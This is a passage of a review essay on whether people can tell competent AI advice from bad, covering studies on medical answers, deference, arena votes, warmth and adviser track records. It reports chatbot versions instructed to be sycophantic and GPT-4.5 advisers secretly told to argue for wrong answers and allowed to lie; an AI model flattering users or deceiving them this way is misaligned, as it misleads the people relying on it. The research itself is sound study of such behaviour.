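People who ask medical questions usually have no answer of their own to give up in favour of the adviser's. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected 150 questions that people had put to doctors on an online forum, and had GPT-3, an early language model, also answer them. Four physicians rated the model's answers as accurate, possibly accurate or inaccurate. The researchers then classed 56% of the answers as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy. In one experiment, 96 lay people each rated ten answers without knowing their source.

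| | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness (1–5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Shekar and colleagues emphasise that readers rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. This is less alarming than it sounds because the doctors' answers were often terse. Hedrih (2025), in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, also points out that doctors on such forums tend to volunteer their time and probably weren't giving the best answers they could.

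The gap between the model's good and bad answers is more relevant to whether people can judge competence. Readers rated the good answers a little higher on all three measures, and the shares they judged valid give a d-prime of about 0.5, close to the figure for Shaw and Nave's first experiment, which used a very different task. The good and bad answers did not differ reliably in length, tone or readability, so readers had little to help them tell the two apart. But the low-accuracy group included answers that most of the physicians had rated only as possibly accurate, so readers who accepted them were not always accepting something false. Readers were also only imagining themselves as patients, and real patients might read more carefully.

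### Is it sensible to defer?

Users often do best to defer to an adviser that is usually right. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out what philosophers call the track-record argument. If a source reliably outperforms you on a subject, you will be right most often by adopting its verdicts outright, because mixing in your own judgement risks spoiling a better one. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be the best policy when the AI is statistically superior.

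The researchers' own data are more favorable to relying on the chatbot than the term "surrender" suggests. Wharton Executive Education's (2026) summary of the research blames the harm on deference to AI, but participants in the first experiment solved about 51% of the puzzles overall with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, and 46% without it. If the gains from right answers and the losses from wrong ones stayed the same, a chatbot would help on average as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time.

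As the AI improves, even a little scepticism can make people less accurate than copying it would. Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time and people reject 7.3% of its right answers and 20.2% of its wrong ones, as participants did in the first experiment. Someone who copied every answer would be right 95% of the time. Someone who rejected answers at those rates would be right at most 89% of the time, even if they replaced every wrong answer they rejected with the right one. At those rates, copying every answer is better whenever the chatbot is right more than about 73% of the time.

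Many users of leading models are now in this position. In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues put their film questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three gave wrong answers about the vehicle in the Italian comedy but often answered the other questions correctly, and stronger models have come out since. Someone who uses such a system every day has good reason to expect a correct answer to a factual question.

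Whether this excuses the participants depends on how we judge reliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes two standards that researchers often confuse. Outcome-graded reliance, the usual standard, requires people to accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Under strategy-graded reliance, people behave appropriately if they defer whenever the AI can be expected to do better than they would. Someone who accepts a rare mistake from a usually excellent adviser therefore meets the strategy standard despite failing the outcome standard.

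Marcoccia and colleagues had the track-record argument in mind when they chose film questions on which the advice was usually wrong. When advice is good, a fall in independent judgement might just be an efficient division of labour, and an experimenter can't easily tell this apart from a failure to think. Following advice that was usually wrong could not count as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But participants may still have had reason to think the tool was reliable. They never saw the model's name or learned that its answers were wrong, and if they thought they were 76% likely to be right, the payment rule made answering the sensible choice. Jones and colleagues likewise found that reliance on AI assistants tended to start high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes, as one would expect from people who arrive with a good opinion of chatbots.

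The effect of payment is harder to explain this way. A few cents don't make an AI more or less reliable, so people who ask it less often when money is at stake probably defer partly to save effort when it isn't. A strong dislike of losing money could also explain some of the change.

The argument is even weaker against Shaw and Nave's third experiment. A user can check a proposed price for the ball in seconds, and participants in the feedback group also learned whenever they had submitted a wrong answer. Many of them still went on following wrong answers. However, seven puzzles gave them little time to lose trust in the chatbot, and the 57.7% includes answers from before they had seen it fail.

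The view that people defer whatever the adviser's quality hardly applies to the medical ratings. Readers in that experiment didn't know which answers came from an AI, so they couldn't have relied on its track record. Their ratings show how little they could tell from the text of an answer, which is a problem for anyone who wants to check advice instead of deferring to it.

Raees and Papangelis call following everything an accurate system suggests compliance rather than appropriate reliance, because the user hasn't told right advice from wrong. The distinction is partly a matter of definition, but it matters in practice when the AI goes outside what it is good at. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) likewise separates the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little overall from the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad. The track-record argument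 justifies a high overall level of reliance, but it doesn't help people spot the cases where the advice is wrong.

Lange thinks the exceptions are especially hard to spot with AI. A human expert who is out of their depth may hesitate or contradict themselves, while an AI system often gives no such sign. Users may also wrongly assume that a system with a good record has already taken account of whatever they know. Lange therefore proposes that people defer to a proven AI by default, but withhold or reconsider that deference when the question lies outside the area in which the AI has proved reliable, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, an equally reliable source disagrees, or the user has evidence that the AI has plausibly not considered.

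The film questions meet two of these conditions. Text-trained models are not good at small visual details, although few users would know that. But a participant who remembered the team in *Bend It Like Beckham* playing in red and white had their own evidence, so under Lange's rule they should have kept their answer whatever the AI's record on other questions.

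## The view that people judge by manner and agreement

Some researchers think people prefer certain AI advisers rather than deferring to all of them alike, but for reasons that have little to do with competence. People may prefer an adviser that agrees with them or answers in a manner they like.

Agreement misled Pescetelli and Yeung's participants when nobody told them the right answers. Economists have since run a similar test using questions people already have opinions about, and they told most participants exactly how the bad adviser chose its answers.

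### The expert and the popular adviser

Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues (2020), in *The Expert and The Charlatan*, asked 272 students at two British universities eleven multiple-choice questions about economics. After answering each question, students saw the answers of two advisers. These were simple scripted programs that displayed only an answer, so students had no tone, explanation or credentials to judge by. One adviser, the expert, had an 85% probability (70% in some sessions) of giving the answer that academic economists agree on, and otherwise answered at random. The other always gave the most popular answer from an earlier survey of ordinary people in Greece, which was right for six of the eleven questions.

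Students knew how accurate the two advisers were but not which was which. They had to pick one to answer the whole questionnaire for them, and most earned more if their adviser did well. In the first experiment, only 15% of 69 students picked the expert, far fewer than the half expected if they had chosen at random. These students didn't know how the popular adviser worked. In the second experiment, the researchers explained this to 203 students with examples, quizzed them on it, and told them that on average 63% of people in the survey had chosen the popular answer. Even so, only about 28% picked the expert, and the improvement over the first experiment could be due to chance.

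The second group had enough information to see through the popular adviser. If they were like the people in the survey, they should have agreed with it on about 63% of questions. A student who was right 47% of the time, which was the average in the first experiment, should have agreed with the expert less often:

0.47 × 0.85 + 0.53 × 0.05 ≈ 0.43

The first product covers the questions that both get right, and the second covers those on which both happen to choose the same one of the three wrong answers. This student would therefore have done best to pick the adviser they agreed with less. Students would have agreed more with the expert only if they got nearly three quarters of the questions right.

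Next, students went through the questionnaire again with their chosen adviser and saw the right answer after each question. They could switch advisers at any time, but by the last question only about half were using the expert. In sessions where the expert did better than the other adviser, a student following Bayes' rule would have chosen it at least 90% of the time, but students chose it about 60% of the time. They updated slowly, like the participants in Biswas and colleagues' experiment. The task was also fairly hard, because students saw only their own adviser's answer next to the right one and had to remember what the other adviser had answered.

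A larger experiment by the same team made the expert easier to identify. Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues (2023), in *‘Identify the Expert’*, recruited 600 people representative of England and Wales in age and sex, and asked them ten two-option economics questions. This time the expert was always right and the popular adviser was right on four questions, and participants knew this. They earned £3.15 for picking the expert and £1.05 for picking the other adviser.

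| What participants saw before choosing | Picked the expert | Picked the expert when the popular adviser had more answers in common |
|---|---|---|
| Their own answers | 32.5% | 17.2% |
| Their own answers and how many were right | 42% | 38.9% |
| Another person's answers and how many were right | 34% | 33.3% |

People who knew how many of the answers were right could usually identify the expert with certainty. If someone got five questions right, an adviser that is always right must agree with them on exactly those five, so an adviser that agreed with them on seven had to be the popular one. Most people did not use this reasoning. Leaving out ties, 63% of those who saw their own score, and 68% of those who saw another person's, chose the adviser with more answers in common.

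People who saw a stranger's answers sided with the adviser that agreed with the stranger. Doing so does nothing for their own self-esteem, which suggests that vanity isn't the main problem. They seem to have treated agreement as evidence of accuracy, which it often is, without noticing that under the rules of this game it was evidence of inaccuracy.

Picking the popular adviser was more reasonable for people who saw only their own answers. The researchers used the confidence each person reported in each answer to calculate which adviser that person should have picked, and it was the expert for only 57 of the 200. So most people who picked the popular adviser chose sensibly given their beliefs about their own knowledge, but those beliefs were badly mistaken. On one question, average confidence was above 80%, although fewer than 30% of participants got it right. The same people might choose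 advisers much better in a field where they are aware of how little they know.

Economics questions whose popular answers are mostly wrong are also close to a worst case for judging advisers by agreement. On easier questions, the popular adviser would often have been right.

### Chatbots that agree with their users

A program that always gives the popular answer will agree with the average person. A chatbot can agree with the individual user, because users often tell it what they think. Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to agree with and flatter their users. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) studied what people think of it in everyday tasks.

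The researchers set up four versions of the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. The objective version was told to judge claims on their merits while staying respectful. The mildly sycophantic version was told to acknowledge the user's view before raising any concerns, and the strongly sycophantic version was told to put agreement ahead of accuracy. The baseline version had no special instructions.

On ordinary knowledge questions, all four versions were right 53% to 54% of the time. In another test, a simulated user kept arguing for a different answer. After this pressure, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic version 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

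Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss three policy proposals, such as a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics, each with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, the objective version scored 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version, and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the baseline. The sycophantic versions did no better than the baseline on any of these ratings, which Naveed and Fain think may be because the baseline was already quite sycophantic.

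The reported accuracy–approval gap compares accuracy and approval measured on different tasks. Participants discussed matters of opinion, so the chatbot had no right answers to abandon, and they had little chance to find out that one version would give way under pressure and another wouldn't. The instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as how often it agreed, so blunt wording could explain the lower ratings. The study shows that people like an agreeable assistant better, and trust it somewhat more, when nothing in the conversation tests its accuracy.

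The versions made less difference to what people did. Participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no reliable difference between versions. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% with the baseline, but the evidence for an overall difference between versions was borderline. In a second study, 198 people drafted two emails, one complaining about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback from one of the versions. People who worked with the objective version added more words than those who worked with the mildly sycophantic one. The finished emails, graded by a language model, did not differ reliably in quality.

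### Agreeing with a decision or with the reasons for it

An adviser can agree with a person's decision but give reasons the person doesn't share, or give reasons the person shares but disagree with the decision. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested which matters more in moral advice in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. Their 121 participants, from Britain and the United States, filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three chatbots.

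One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare a work presentation. For a participant whose questionnaire answers put kindness above achievement, one chatbot would recommend the party because going shows care for the friend. Another would recommend it because going would be good for the participant's reputation. The third would recommend staying home because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

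Participants said which chatbot they would want to ask about a similar decision. In 40% of cases they chose the one that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision, in 31% the one that shared both their reasons and their decision, and in 29% the one that shared only their decision. This counts against the idea that people just want to hear that they are right. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative they hadn't considered if it appeals to something they care about.

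However, participants never said what they would do. Park and colleagues inferred it from the values questionnaire, and someone who cares more about kindness than achievement may still want to stay at home and prepare. So some who chose the dissenting chatbot may have agreed with it.

The preference also disappeared when participants chose among the same chatbots for new tasks without seeing their replies. They turned down all three in 12% of cases when they would only be asking for advice, 27% when a chatbot would draft a message for them to check, and 38% when it would act on their behalf. Apparently, sharing people's values isn't enough to persuade them to let a chatbot decide for them.

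### What wins comparison votes

Public arenas collect far more judgements of AI answers than any experiment. On these websites, people type in a question, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they think is better. The site then ranks the models by these votes.

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed votes from the popular arena LMArena. They selected 2,773 mathematical questions with a definite answer and had two language models mark the responses. The markers agreed in 2,143 cases, and in 23% of those (roughly 490 votes) one response was right and the other wrong. Voters picked the right response in 74% of these votes. The other 26% may include ties, so the share who preferred the wrong response could be smaller.

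We can compare this with the earlier experiments by converting it to d-prime. When people choose between two answers side by side, the formula is:

d′ = √2 × z(share of correct choices)

For 74%, this gives about 0.91 if there were no ties, which is better than four of the five conditions in Shaw and Nave's experiments. But unlike Shaw and Nave's participants, voters chose their own questions, and some must have known the answers already. For example, users asked 205 times how many r's there are in "strawberry", a well-known test for chatbots. When voters picked the wrong answer, it tended to be on problems with complicated formulas or fiddly arithmetic, such as discounts and taxes.

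In the 67% of cases where both responses were correct, voters still picked a winner 56% of the time. Style probably decided many of these votes, but voters had no single favourite style. Half of the winning responses were concise, and nearly half added context or explanation beyond the minimum. Some votes may be meaningless. When a user typed only a greeting such as "hi there", the replies were often almost the same, but voters still picked a winner 79% of the time.

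*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) measured style more precisely, using 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. It estimated how each feature of an answer related to its chance of winning, controlling for the other features and for the model that wrote it.

| Feature (one standard deviation more than the rival answer) | Increase in the odds of winning | Chance of winning an otherwise even contest |
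|---|---|---|
| More varied vocabulary | 16.8% | 53.9% |
| More bold text | 11.0% | 52.6% |
| Greater length | 8.3% | 52.0% |

These advantages are small, and they are hard to separate because long answers also tend to contain more bold text and lists. Length seemed to matter most among shorter answers, where the increase in the odds was 44.6%, compared with 6.3% among longer ones. This makes sense if voters care about completeness, because a short answer is more likely to have left something out.

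### Warmth

The votes can't show whether style causes people to prefer an answer, since answers with more bold text may also be better in other ways. Experiments on warmth avoid this problem because the researchers decide how friendly the chatbot is.

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, ran more than 2,000 exchanges with 115 people, most of them young adults. About half talked to a chatbot whose hidden instructions set its warmth and competence separately to a minimal, medium or maximal level. Raising competence from minimal to maximal increased trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, while the same change in warmth increased it by 0.6. Warmth beyond the medium level made no further difference to trust, though a warm chatbot clearly seemed more human than a cold one.

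The other participants talked to a chatbot that expressed different degrees of empathy. They trusted it about half a point more when it seemed to understand what they were thinking, but no more when it seemed to share their feelings.

These results suggest that people care much more about competence than about friendliness. But Kadambi and colleagues describe competence in terms of capability and coherence, and incoherence is easy to spot in a chatbot's replies. A fluent, well-organised wrong answer might have seemed competent. Warmth also raised participants' ratings of the chatbot's competence by about 0.4 points, so its manner affected judgements of its ability. Because participants only rated the chatbot, the experiment can't show whether they would have followed its advice.

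In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was either warm or neutral. They randomised which three of the chatbot's six answers were right. They chose questions on which search results easily mislead people, such as which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer is a tigress from Champawat in India, but the chatbot sometimes answered "a mosquito". The warm answers were the neutral ones rewritten to give the same information with "Amazing question!" at the start, emojis and a friendly closing line. Participants could open a web search with one click, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

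When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one. The two versions differed only in manner, so manner must have caused this. The true effect of warmth could be larger than the measured effect, because participants rated even the neutral chatbot as fairly warm (4.8 out of 7, against 5.7 for the warm one).

The search button did not solve the problem. Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots. Some checked every answer and others checked none. People who consulted another AI source tended to answer more questions correctly, but those who visited ordinary websites did not.

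Earlier research on warmth is mixed. Yazan and colleagues cite one study in which a warm manner did not make people more willing to accept a chatbot, and another in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though it gave worse guidance. Kadambi and colleagues' small effect on trust is compatible with the effect on agreement with wrong answers, since a little extra trust can change the decision of someone who has no idea which answer is right.

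### Which cues are valid?

Judging an adviser by manner or agreement is a mistake only if these cues don't go with competence, and a cue can be valid for some users and misleading for others. Agreement works best for people who already know the subject well and so need an adviser least. In the 2023 economics experiment, people who got at least eight of the ten questions right picked the expert 80% to 100% of the time, which they could do just by choosing the adviser that agreed with them. Among people with fewer than six right answers, the figure was mostly between 10% and 50%.

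All four versions of Naveed and Fain's chatbot did equally well on ordinary knowledge questions, so users could not tell from an agreeable manner how much a version knew. But the agreeable versions were more likely to abandon right answers under pressure. Anyone who knew this would have trusted them less, at least when arguing with them about facts, yet participants trusted them no less than the baseline.

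Presentation is harder to assess because it is mixed up with correctness in the same votes. The 74% figure for mathematical questions is well above chance, but it doesn't tell us how often voters recognised the right answer. Suppose voters recognise it in some share k of cases and otherwise choose the better-presented answer, which is the right one in some share m of cases:

share of correct choices = k + (1 − k) × m

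If presentation has nothing to do with correctness, m is 50%, and voters must recognise the right answer 48% of the time to reach 74%. If right answers are better presented in 60% of cases, voters need to recognise them only 35% of the time. In that case, voting for the better-presented answer would be sensible for someone who couldn't do the maths.

Zilinskas and colleagues found some evidence for such a link. If formatting only distracted voters, a ranking that corrects for it should match tests of ability more closely. They compared the original and corrected rankings with seven such tests, none of which uses votes. The corrected ranking matched all seven slightly less well, though all of these differences could be due to chance. Correction can still change a single model's rank a lot. On the live French leaderboard in July 2026, a correction for length and formatting moved GPT-5.3 from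 47th place to first.

They also found signs that voters rely less on formatting when they have seen more of a conversation. In conversations with a single question, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning, compared with 3.1% in conversations with two or more questions. The advantage of a varied vocabulary, which people notice only by reading the answer, hardly changed. But users decide whether to ask a second question, and those who do may already have been more careful readers.

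## Do people need to be shown the right answers?

The French votes hint that people judge a chatbot better after longer contact with it. If so, regular users might work out for themselves which chatbots deserve their trust. Jones and colleagues tested this in four experiments in which people consulted the same adviser five times. The researchers controlled how often the adviser was right and whether participants found out if its answers were right.

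People who learn from experience should come to follow a good adviser more than a bad one, whereas people who defer to any fluent adviser should follow both about equally, even after seeing the bad one fail.

### Five conversations with one adviser

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. One question asks whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone drops a rock from a floating canoe into the pool. The level goes down, because a rock in a canoe displaces its own weight in water and a sunken rock displaces only its own volume. In a pilot with 90 other students, 19% got this question right, and average accuracy on all 30 was 47%.

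Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser in a chat window and answered each one again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In hidden instructions, the researchers told it which answer to argue for, allowed it to lie and encouraged it to build rapport. Participants knew only that they were talking to "an advisor" that might not always be correct. They could talk for up to five minutes per question, but conversations in the first experiment averaged just over one minute.

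The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. It argued for the right answer in all four, in two or in none, depending on the participant's group. The researchers chose two questions that the participant had confidently got right and two they had confidently got wrong. In every group, the adviser agreed with the participant on two questions and disagreed on two.

In the fifth conversation, every adviser contradicted the participant. In the first two experiments, the question was one the participant had been very unsure of, and a random draw decided whether their first answer was right. The adviser was therefore right about half the time in every group, so any difference between groups must have come from the adviser's record.

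### With and without the right answers

The 123 students in the first experiment saw the right answer after each conversation, but the 128 in the second did not. The table shows how many switched from their own answer to the adviser's in the last conversation.

| Adviser's record over four conversations | Right answers shown | Right answers not shown |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 95% | 90% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% |
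| All wrong | 61% | 89% |

The adviser's record clearly mattered when people were shown the right answers, but it made no difference when they weren't. Even with the answers shown, the gap between the half-right and always-wrong advisers could be due to chance.

Even the students who saw the right answers trusted the always-wrong adviser too much. Four wrong answers in a row would bring the estimate of the user in the Bayes' rule example down from 60% to 30%. Participants' average confidence in their answer to the last question was only 21 out of 100, which Jones and colleagues treat as about a 60% chance of being right. If the adviser then contradicts this answer, the chance that the answer is right rises:

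(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 0.78

So someone who went by the record alone should have kept their answer, yet 61% switched. They could also consider the adviser's arguments, but these were a poor guide to whether the adviser was right. Across all three groups, advisers persuaded people 82% of the time when arguing for a wrong answer in this round and 76% when arguing for a right one, a difference that could be due to chance.

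The second experiment is weaker evidence than its similar results across groups make it seem. About nine in ten people switched in every group, which left little room for a difference between groups. The researchers also ran the two experiments at different times, so the students in them may have differed in other ways.

### Talking people out of what they know

The third experiment dealt with both problems. The researchers randomly assigned 420 students to see the right answers or not. The last conversation was now about the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. This experiment had no half-right adviser. Half of the groups had no conversations and saw only a one-line hint from "the LLM Assistant" stating which answer was correct.

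| | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, right answers shown | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, right answers not shown | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, right answers shown | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, right answers not shown | 19% | 16% |

Among the people who talked to the adviser and saw the right answers, a good record more than tripled the share who switched. Without the right answers, more people switched for the always-wrong adviser than for the always-right one, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size in groups this small. By a rough calculation, the data are also consistent with a real gap of up to about 10 points in favour of the better adviser, so the experiment rules out strong learning without the right answers but could have missed weak learning.

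Learning that the adviser was good harmed people in this experiment. Two thirds of those who had seen it succeed four times gave up a correct answer that they had been almost sure of. That was reasonable, because they had just found out that two of their most confident answers were wrong and that the adviser had been right about both. Confidence was a poor guide across all participants, who were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with a confidence of 90 or more.

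People switched more often after a conversation (42%) than after a hint (17%), but the adviser's record mattered for both. When participants were shown the right answers, a good record multiplied the odds of switching by roughly five for hints and by seven or eight for conversations, a difference that could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues therefore suggest that participants may have learned how far to believe the adviser much as they would learn to read any other cue, without building up a special trust through talking. Changes in participants' confidence point slightly the other way. A good record affected these changes about twice as much in conversations as in hints, though the difference was only just statistically significant.

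### What participants noticed for themselves

People who never saw the right answers were still more likely to accept correct advice than incorrect advice. In the second experiment, when the adviser contradicted participants in their first conversation, it persuaded them 88% of the time if it was right and 54% of the time if it was wrong. They had no record to judge it by yet, so they must have been reacting to its arguments.

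Jones and colleagues call this a truth advantage. They combined the data from all four experiments to find out when it appears. In first conversations, AI advisers changed people's minds 82% of the time when they argued for the right answer and 60% when they argued for the wrong one, a d-prime of about 0.66. In last conversations, the rates were 81% and 78%, a d-prime of about 0.1.

Confidence explains much of this. The last conversations in the first two experiments were about questions people were unsure of. The researchers estimate that a right answer is about 17 percentage points more persuasive than a wrong one to someone whose confidence is 90, but only about one point more to someone whose confidence is 50. Almost all of the difference came from people whose first answer was right. As their confidence rose from 50 to 90, their predicted chance of switching fell from 82% to 60%. For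 people whose first answer was wrong, it fell only from 83% to 77%. People who knew the answer presumably had reasons for it and could find fault with a case against it.

The truth advantage also depended on conversation. One-line hints without feedback were about as persuasive when they were wrong (32%) as when they were right (25%). Some wrong answers are hard to defend at any length. For example, one question asks when a jar was half full if the sourdough starter in it doubles in size every day and fills the jar on day 10 (the answer is day 9). GPT-4.5 gave up in 54% of the conversations in which it had to argue for day 5. Excluding every conversation in which an adviser gave up reduced the overall truth advantage to borderline statistical significance, but the link with confidence remained.

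Participants also had some idea of how good their adviser was. In the second experiment, they rated on a seven-point scale how often it had been wrong. The always-right adviser scored 3.0, and the half-right and always-wrong advisers both scored 4.0. In the third experiment, people who had talked to an adviser without seeing the right answers did not reliably rate the worse adviser as wrong more often, though they found it less persuasive and more deceptive.

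None of this carried over to the last conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable, unless some authority confirms their suspicion.

A simpler explanation is that participants had too little evidence. Suppose they counted the adviser as right whenever they ended up agreeing with it. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, the always-right adviser persuaded participants in 83% of their disagreements and the always-wrong one in 53%. Each adviser also agreed with the participant twice, so participants would have counted the always-right adviser as right about 3.7 times out of four and the always-wrong one about 3.1 times. From those counts, the user in the Bayes' rule example would estimate the advisers' accuracy at about 76% and 68%. After seeing the right answers, the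 same user would estimate 80% and 30%.

Someone who has a 60% chance of being right, and who estimates the two advisers' accuracy at 76% and 68%, should switch when either adviser contradicts them. On this account, the participants in the second experiment behaved mostly sensibly, but were unlucky that half of the adviser's wrong answers matched their own mistakes.

### Why earlier experiments found more learning

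These results seem to contradict Pescetelli and Yeung's finding that people gave more weight to better advisers even when they weren't shown the right answers. Jones and colleagues had predicted the same result for their own participants and offer several reasons why it didn't happen.

One possible explanation is that two-option answers reveal less about an adviser's competence than numerical ones, because a wrong choice between two options rarely looks absurd. This can't be the whole explanation, because Pescetelli and Yeung also used two-option questions.

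Another possible reason is that a chatbot can explain away an implausible answer, which a recorded voice saying "left" or "right" can't do. But the one-line hints came without arguments, and people who didn't see the right answers still followed good and bad hints about equally often. So the failure can occur without fluent arguments, though they may still contribute to it in conversations, which also contain clues that a bare hint lacks.

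The explanation that best fits the design is that Pescetelli and Yeung's participants could use agreement as a clue to an adviser's quality. Jones and colleagues' participants were confident in all of their first four answers but right on exactly half, and the adviser agreed with them exactly half the time, so they could not judge its quality from agreement.

The number of rounds matters too. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants heard 100 answers from each adviser, and those in Jones and colleagues' study heard four before the test. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) is a useful comparison because it left agreement free to vary and used tasks of different lengths. In its nine experiments, with 360 people in total, participants spent time with each of two computerised advisers and then chose which one to hear from in each round.

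The longer task was a version of Pescetelli and Yeung's dots task, with 60 rounds per adviser before participants chose. In the shorter one, participants answered questions about the dates of historical events, with 10 or 15 rounds per adviser. Some experiments compared an adviser that was right 80% of the time with one that was right about 60% of the time. Others varied how often the advisers agreed with the participant, or compared an accurate adviser with an agreeable one.

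| Adviser chosen | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate rather than less accurate | 57% | 45% | 67% |
| More agreeable rather than less agreeable | 61% | 63% | 52% |
| Accurate rather than agreeable | 54% | 49% | 83% |

The figures of 45%, 49%, 52% and 54% could all be due to chance. Without feedback, people picked out the more accurate adviser only in the long task, and they barely did so there.

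The agreement formula explains why the short task was so hard. Participants were right on 59% of the dates questions before hearing any advice, so the better adviser agreed with them only about four percentage points more often than the worse one. Over 15 rounds, the worse adviser would by chance have agreed at least as often as the better one for nearly half of participants. In the dots task, with an eight-point gap and 60 rounds, that would have happened for roughly one participant in five.

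People who received feedback in the dates task did well with the same 15 rounds, and they stopped favouring the adviser that agreed with them. When they had to choose between an accurate adviser and an agreeable one, they picked the accurate one 83% of the time. People without feedback split evenly overall, but individuals differed widely, with some always choosing the agreeable adviser and others always choosing the accurate one. Jaquiery and Yeung don't know whether these preferences were lasting, since each person took part only once.

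People seem to judge machine-learning models in a similar way. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) found that people who knew nothing about a model's performance decided how much to rely on it by how often it agreed with them where they felt confident. This changed once they had information about its overall performance.

Outside the laboratory, nobody fixes how often a chatbot agrees with its user. With enough conversations on subjects they know something about, users could therefore learn a little more about its competence than Jones and colleagues' participants did. They would lose this advantage if the chatbot adjusted its answers to what they already think.

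### What counts as being shown the right answer

Participants who were shown the right answers in these experiments got them immediately, from a source they had no reason to doubt. People rarely get such feedback in everyday life. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial or career advice may arrive years later and depend on much besides the advice. Someone who doesn't get a job after a chatbot rewrote their application can't tell whether the chatbot was to blame. Questions about history, politics or a quarrel with a friend may never have a settled answer. The researchers compared perfect feedback with none, so their experiments don't show how much people would learn from feedback that is late, partial or doubtful.

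Feedback doesn't guarantee good judgement either. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people who received payment and feedback still followed more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers. Jones and colleagues didn't pay participants for accuracy, and payment might have made them try harder. Payment probably wouldn't have helped much in the groups without feedback, because trying harder wouldn't have shown participants how often the adviser had been right. But it might have made them argue harder with the adviser and so notice more of its errors.

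### Human advisers

In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared AI advisers with human ones. They recruited American adults online instead of students, and used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Some participants talked to GPT-5 and others to a fellow participant, whom the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. Everyone who received advice saw the right answers. The adviser was right in either all or half of the first four conversations. In the final conversation, the adviser contradicted the participant on a question they felt sure about.

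With GPT-5 as the adviser, 90% of people switched to its answer after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. With human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a gap that could be due to chance. The adviser's record made a larger difference with GPT-5 than with humans, and this result was statistically significant. It held when the researchers excluded nearly half of the GPT-5 group, who had talked to GPT-5 only because no human partner was available.

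People can still learn about other people, as Yaniv and Kleinberger's participants did when they saw the right answers. In the fourth experiment, participants noticed the human advisers' records too. They rated those with a perfect record as wrong less often (2.8 on the seven-point scale) than those with a mixed one (4.0), much as they did for GPT-5 (2.4 and 4.0). But a perfect record made little difference to how likely participants said they would be to follow a human adviser in real life. They gave human advisers 4.3 after a perfect record and 3.8 after a mixed one, which is not a reliable difference, while they gave GPT-5 5.4 and 4.0.

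Jones and colleagues offer two explanations. People may think of a machine as consistent, and so treat its past performance as a better guide to what it will do next than a human's. Or the human advisers may have undermined their own records by explaining right answers badly. When arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. One of them claimed that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". Participants who had just heard such an explanation might well have thought the adviser was right by luck.

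The third experiment is consistent with both accounts. A good record helped one-line hints, which contain no explanation that could undermine it, but participants also knew the hints came from an AI. Testing one-line hints from people would help separate the two accounts. If a good record helped those hints as much as it helped the AI's, bad explanations would be the more likely cause.

GPT-5 was also more persuasive than human advisers from the start. In the first conversation, it persuaded 83% of the people it contradicted, while human advisers persuaded 50%. After a perfect record, GPT-5's figure rose only to 90%, and the increase could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and is more often lost than gained. But the comparison is uneven, because an adviser with a perfect record was right in the first conversation and only half the time in the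 last. A fairer starting point is the first conversation with advisers in the mixed group, which were right about half the time. GPT-5 persuaded 74% of people there, so a perfect record probably did make it more persuasive. In a broader version of this comparison, the increase was borderline.

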